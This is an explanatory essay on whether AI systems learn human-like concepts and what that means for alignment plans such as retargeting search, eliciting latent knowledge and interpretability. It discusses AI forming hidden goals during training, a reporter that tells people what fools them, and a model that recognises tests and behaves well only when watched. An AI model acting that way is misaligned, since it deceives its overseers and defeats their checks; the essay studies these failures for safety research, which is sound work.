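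The language models of 2026 probably meet the plan's requirements for concepts, since they learned from human text and practise a wide range of tasks. It is much less clear that they contain a single search that engineers could redirect. Wentworth himself wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence. A slightly wrong target could be disastrous, and the target might lose its meaning if the system reorganised its concepts as it learned.

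### Goals that form before anyone looks

Soto raised a further problem in his conversation with Wentworth. He wasn't very worried about senses, because developers can train an AI on the large-scale tasks that people care about. But during training, an AI may form a goal different from the one its developers reward. By the time they look inside, it might care about "molecular squiggles", tiny arrangements of molecules that mean nothing to people. Some of its concepts might also have changed to track them, so that people could no longer understand what it was doing.

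Soto suggested that developers could check the AI's concepts throughout training and step in when they began to change. The number of checks needed depends on how quickly a new goal can reshape those concepts. In a training run of a million steps, developers would need about 100 checks if the reshaping takes 10,000 steps, but 100,000 if it takes ten. Soto worried that the number might reach a trillion, though he doubted that goals change concepts so easily. In Wentworth's 2022 plan, engineers likewise retarget the search repeatedly while it is still forming.

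Acting on the checks is also risky, because if developers discard every version that looks strange, they may end up with one whose strange concepts are harder to find. Wentworth feared that trial and error would fail in this way.

Soto also saw a more hopeful possibility. If an AI's concepts come from ordinary tasks, it may struggle to form a goal about squiggles. If it did form one, it might do its tasks badly, and further training would remove the goal.

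Wentworth replied that a general intelligence can learn any natural abstraction when it needs to, so he thinks he could understand squiggles once he paid attention to them. He also expects a dangerous AI to know the most widely useful concepts already, including most general properties of humans.

His reply is stronger on pointing an AI at our concepts than on understanding the AI. An AI that can learn any natural abstraction can learn ours, whatever it cares about. But people have to find the squiggles before they can pay attention to them, and may have little time. The promise also covers only natural abstractions, and an AI's final goal may not be one. One participant in the discussion added that engineers may need to recognise the original goal to know what to overwrite. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero had an easier job because they knew the rules and the aim of the game.

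### Asking the AI what it knows

Another plan is to have the AI tell us what it knows. In a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens, the AI might predict that the picture will look normal because it knows about the trick. The problem is to train the AI to answer "Is the diamond still there?" with what it knows.

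Developers can train it on cases where they are sure of the answer, but two strategies will fit all of those cases. One translates the AI's knowledge into human terms. The other predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. They give the same answers until someone fools the cameras. Then the first would report the theft, and the second would say that the diamond is safe. The same ambiguity arises in *Alignment By Default*, where a network could learn either what people want or how raters judge.

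Natural abstractions would make honest translation easier. If the AI represents the world as objects such as diamonds, a short program can do the translation, and training tends to favour simple solutions. If it represents the world as atoms, the translator has to specify which of countless arrangements count as the diamond being in the vault, and imitating a person may be simpler. The report's standard example is a mismatch of this kind, between people who think about solid objects and fluids and an AI that uses "atoms and the void" (quoted in a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*).

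Christiano and his co-authors wanted a method that would work even in this worst case, so in principle their plan needs none of the four conditions, only an AI that has observed enough to know the answer. They left the problem open. A partial solution that relies on simple translations would need shared resolution above all. Language models in 2026 describe the world mostly at the scale of human text, which makes everyday questions a fairly easy case. A materials model that represents atoms directly is closer to the worst case.

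A researcher who once worked with Yudkowsky recalls that Yudkowsky was the more hopeful of the two about this problem. Yudkowsky apparently expected a concept such as the carbon atoms in a diamond to stay stable as an AI's knowledge grew.

One participant in the discussion argued that the problem solves itself, because a capable AI can always work out what people would call "the company" or "accepting a plan". Wentworth replied, partly to test the argument, that the AI might predict people's words without using their concepts. Exam coaches tell students to choose the answer the examiner will mark as correct. An AI that took this advice to the extreme would model the examiner as a physical system and ignore what the question means, so it would answer wrongly whenever the examiner was wrong.

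### Reading the concepts directly

Interpretability researchers can look for an AI's concepts in its internal activity instead of trusting its answers. Searching for a known concept, such as deception, requires the AI to have something close to the human version, so human data helps most. Finding concepts that nobody has named also requires people to be able to learn them, which gets harder with every sense, scale or goal that the AI doesn't share with humans.

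Natural abstractions would help here as well. A reviewer of Wentworth's work suggested that if part of a network corresponds to a natural abstraction, a researcher should be able to identify the abstraction from a few examples that activate that part. Otherwise the examples could mislead. For example, if a unit responded to heads and thumbs but no other part of the body, ten pictures of heads would suggest the wrong concept.

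Human values are a harder target than trees or heads. Wentworth admits in *Alignment By Default* that researchers don't know what kind of mathematical object to look for, so they might not recognise a representation of values if they found one.

The search for known concepts already has practical uses. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and seemed to find none. But the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Nanda says the work of Anthropic's interpretability team on this problem was one of the cases that influenced his own team's move towards more practical research.

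People also have the concept "This is a test", and the model had read a great deal of human writing about tests. The case shows that researchers in 2025 could use human-like concepts in a leading language model, but not that they could understand an unfamiliar one. Understanding unfamiliar concepts remains a problem for scientific models, in which researchers have mostly looked for features that match existing labels.

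An AI's own intentions may be especially hard to read. Researchers can find a network's concept of a tree by showing it pictures of trees and watching what becomes active. But as another commenter on Wentworth's alignment plans pointed out, they can't show the network a picture of its own plan to do something.

### Concepts that involve the AI itself

In 2022 Yudkowsky described the thinking of AI systems as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth took this to be the main difference between his views and Yudkowsky's. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he writes that Yudkowsky expects AI concepts to be fundamentally alien, "at least in the places which matter".

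In his answer under the post, Yudkowsky expects some overlap in concepts that only serve to predict the natural world, and he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less overlap in concepts about what the AI can do, and the least in concepts that depend partly on the AI's own workings.

Yudkowsky's example is "easy to understand". Whether a problem is easy depends on who is solving it. People call a problem easy because it takes them little effort, but an AI may have nothing like effort. It might instead have seven categories for how well seven different methods work on a problem. He thinks human values are heavily reflective in this way, and so is corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it. Many human values concern people's own pain and delight, or control over their own futures, whereas a robot that only wanted less blue in the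 world would hardly need to refer to itself.

Reflective concepts differ between people too. After a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest may say a couple was never married, while their neighbours say they were. The priest and the neighbours have similar brains, so Yudkowsky's argument implies a much larger gap between people and AI systems.

Wentworth agrees that an AI won't apply "easy to understand" to itself as people do. But an AI that predicts people might well need the concept "easy for a human to understand", and he thinks engineers could use that concept as long as they don't expect the AI to care about it. Another commenter makes a similar case for values, since predicting people requires keeping track of what they are trying to achieve. One objection is that people often don't pursue what they say they value. The commenter replies that stated values still affect what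 people say and do, so a good predictor needs them too.

If Wentworth is right, Yudkowsky's argument doesn't affect most of the pointing problem. An AI can have an accurate concept of human pain without feeling pain itself, just as blind adults know what an object's colour depends on. The argument is stronger against plans that require an AI to apply a concept to itself, for example to judge whether it is resisting correction. Wentworth now suspects that even corrigibility isn't really reflective. He thinks it may amount to pursuing a goal only as a step towards something else, which an AI could learn by watching any cooperative project.

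Another objection is that people's concepts may not be definite enough for an AI to find. A thermostat could be said to want its sensor, the room or the whole world to be at 20 degrees, and nothing about the thermostat settles which. The commenter who raised this objection suggests that people would look just as indefinite to a superintelligence. An AI would then have to interpret what people mean, and more intelligence alone wouldn't lead every AI to the same interpretation.

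Yudkowsky also worries that developers can't reliably point a machine-learning system at a goal they choose, even if the system has the right concept. Wentworth agrees that training alone won't do this, so he places his hopes in methods such as retargeting.

### Choosing the conditions

Developers can try to meet the four conditions by training on human-made data, setting broad tasks and using sensors that work at a human scale. If the aim is to point an AI to human concepts, it doesn't matter whether the AI and humans agree because of the world's structure or because they share data. An AI that learned about the metre from human text has the concept people want to refer to, even though nothing in nature favours that unit. The objection that conditional convergence is almost trivial is therefore a much smaller problem for an alignment plan than for the hypothesis itself.

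The difference matters again once a system moves on from human data. A concept that helps to predict the world, such as distance, should survive further training because it will still be useful. A concept that exists only because people use it could fade if the new tasks never involve people.

The evidence on how far new kinds of training change a model's concepts comes largely from systems that started without human text. AlphaZero and Evo 2 both learned concepts that people already had, so neither is evidence that self-generated or scientific data destroys human concepts that are useful for the task. But both also formed features that people lacked or can't readily label, which makes the systems harder to understand. Language models that start from human text and then practise are a milder case, though their reward can favour whatever satisfies the people or programs that check the answers.

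Each choice has a price in capability.

Human-made data limits a system to what people have thought to record. If AlphaZero had learned only to imitate human games, its training would not have rewarded it for finding moves that strong human players overlook.

Broad tasks push a system towards concepts that serve many goals, but a specialised system usually does its one job with less computation. Broad tasks also produce the general ability that Wentworth considers both useful and dangerous, so developers who choose them to get shared concepts increase the harm the system could do if its goal turns out to be wrong.

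Limiting a system to **human-scale sensors** rules out much of science. A system that can't read DNA or the positions of atoms can design proteins or materials only by relying on what people have written about them.

Developers could try to avoid the last problem by training a scientific model to match its data with human descriptions. Suppose a protein's structure contains 10 bits of useful information and its written description covers 3 of them. According to the theorems about learning from two senses, an encoder trained only to match the two would, in the ideal case, keep those 3 bits and discard the other 7, which are the reason for using the new data. Adding a second encoder that keeps the 7 would restore the capability, but also the part that people don't understand.

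The same trade-off applies to Wentworth's own hopes. He wants a strong AI to start mostly with hard science and engineering, and he often doesn't imagine talking to it in ordinary language. A system built for such work would need few concepts that involve itself or human feelings, which would avoid much of what Yudkowsky fears. But it would learn from the kinds of data that people are least able to perceive.

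For some of this work, people can test results without understanding the concepts behind them. A laboratory can measure whether a new protein binds its target, whatever features the model used to design it. Such tests don't help when the failure stays hidden or can't be undone, as with a system that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested.
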